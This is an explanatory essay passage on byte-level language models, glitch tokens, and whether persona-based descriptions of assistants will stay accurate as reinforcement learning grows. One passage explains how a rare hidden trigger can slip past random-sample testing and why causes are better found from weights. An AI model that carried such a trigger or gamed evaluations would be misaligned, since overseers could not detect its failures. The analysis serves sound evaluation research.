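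Reading bytes one at a time is expensive, because the network has to process several times as many positions. The Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, therefore groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small helper model predicts each next byte, and its uncertainty is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the 256 values. A new patch begins where *H* is high. After "strawberr" the next letter is almost certain, so the patch continues, while the start of a new word is harder to guess and usually begins another patch. The large network runs once per patch, and smaller networks convert bytes to patches and back.

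H-Net learns where to divide text as part of its own training, without a separate helper model. It compares the activations at neighbouring positions and starts a new segment where they differ enough. The segments can therefore adapt to whatever helps the network predict text, whereas byte-pair encoding fixes them beforehand by counting how often pairs of symbols occur together.

Either design removes the usual cause of glitch tokens. The model reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as common letters, so the name has no entry of its own that could go untrained. Thirteen of the 256 byte values may still be untrained because they never occur in valid text in the standard encoding, but no ordinary message contains them. Both designs also give the model direct access to the letters of a word, which should help with spelling but probably less with counting, since most of Llama's counting errors remained when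 Zheng and colleagues gave it single characters.

Other failures don't come from tokenization, so a byte-level model can still choose the option marked "A" too often, call "heads" too often, or give a familiar riddle's answer to an altered version. Learned segments might also cause new errors, which would be harder to find because there is no fixed vocabulary to search.

Byte-level models remain mostly a research subject, and no widely used assistant is known to read bytes directly. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues described byte-pair encoding as the method behind most modern tokenizers. All ten models in their study used it, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, though a study of glitch tokens would naturally choose such models. For now, changing the input is more practical than switching to a byte-level model. The lookup table from the same study reduced the average share of glitch tokens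 from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent without changing the network or its tokenizer.

### Will character descriptions get better or worse?

People who follow language models closely tend to agree that the exact wording of a prompt matters less than it used to, but they disagree about why, and so about what will happen next.

On one view, reinforcement learning strengthens the human-like character over everything else a base model might do with a text, so models increasingly respond to requests as a person would. Character descriptions should then become more accurate. On the opposing view, the old quirks are disappearing because reinforcement learning is moving models away from their pre-training text. The characters also came from that text, so more of this training should eventually make a model's behaviour depend on whatever earned rewards, whether or not it resembles a person's.

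Marks and colleagues think these failures could grow or shrink. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning can play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so skilled pursuit of a goal doesn't require a character. The researchers expect a language model to reuse its characters as long as this is an easy way to satisfy the training. That might change if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as reading industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. The failures might instead shrink because each new model is pre-trained on text about earlier assistants, which may help it learn more clearly which character it should play.

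The evidence is mixed on how much post-training adds to a model's abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seem to have acquired new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles.

They also report that the persona selection model did not become a weaker guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They call this an intuitive impression, and they are judging a theory they proposed. A proper test would be to write down predictions from the character description before each new model came out and then count how many were right.

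The count would have to separate ordinary requests from rare ones, because each forecast could be right about a different kind. A model might answer nearly every everyday question as a sensible person would and still fail in a less human way when a message contains something unusual. Suppose one message in 50,000 contains such a trigger, and the model fails every time. A test of 1,000 random messages would miss the failure 98 per cent of the time. A test would need about 150,000 messages to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, and a new model with a different but equally rare trigger would look the same in these tests.

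Rare failures are easier to find by looking for their causes. Land and Bartolo could pick out likely glitch tokens from a model's weights without waiting for a user to type one. No such method existed for the three dashes that made Claude Opus 5 write stories, and users discovered their effect by chance.
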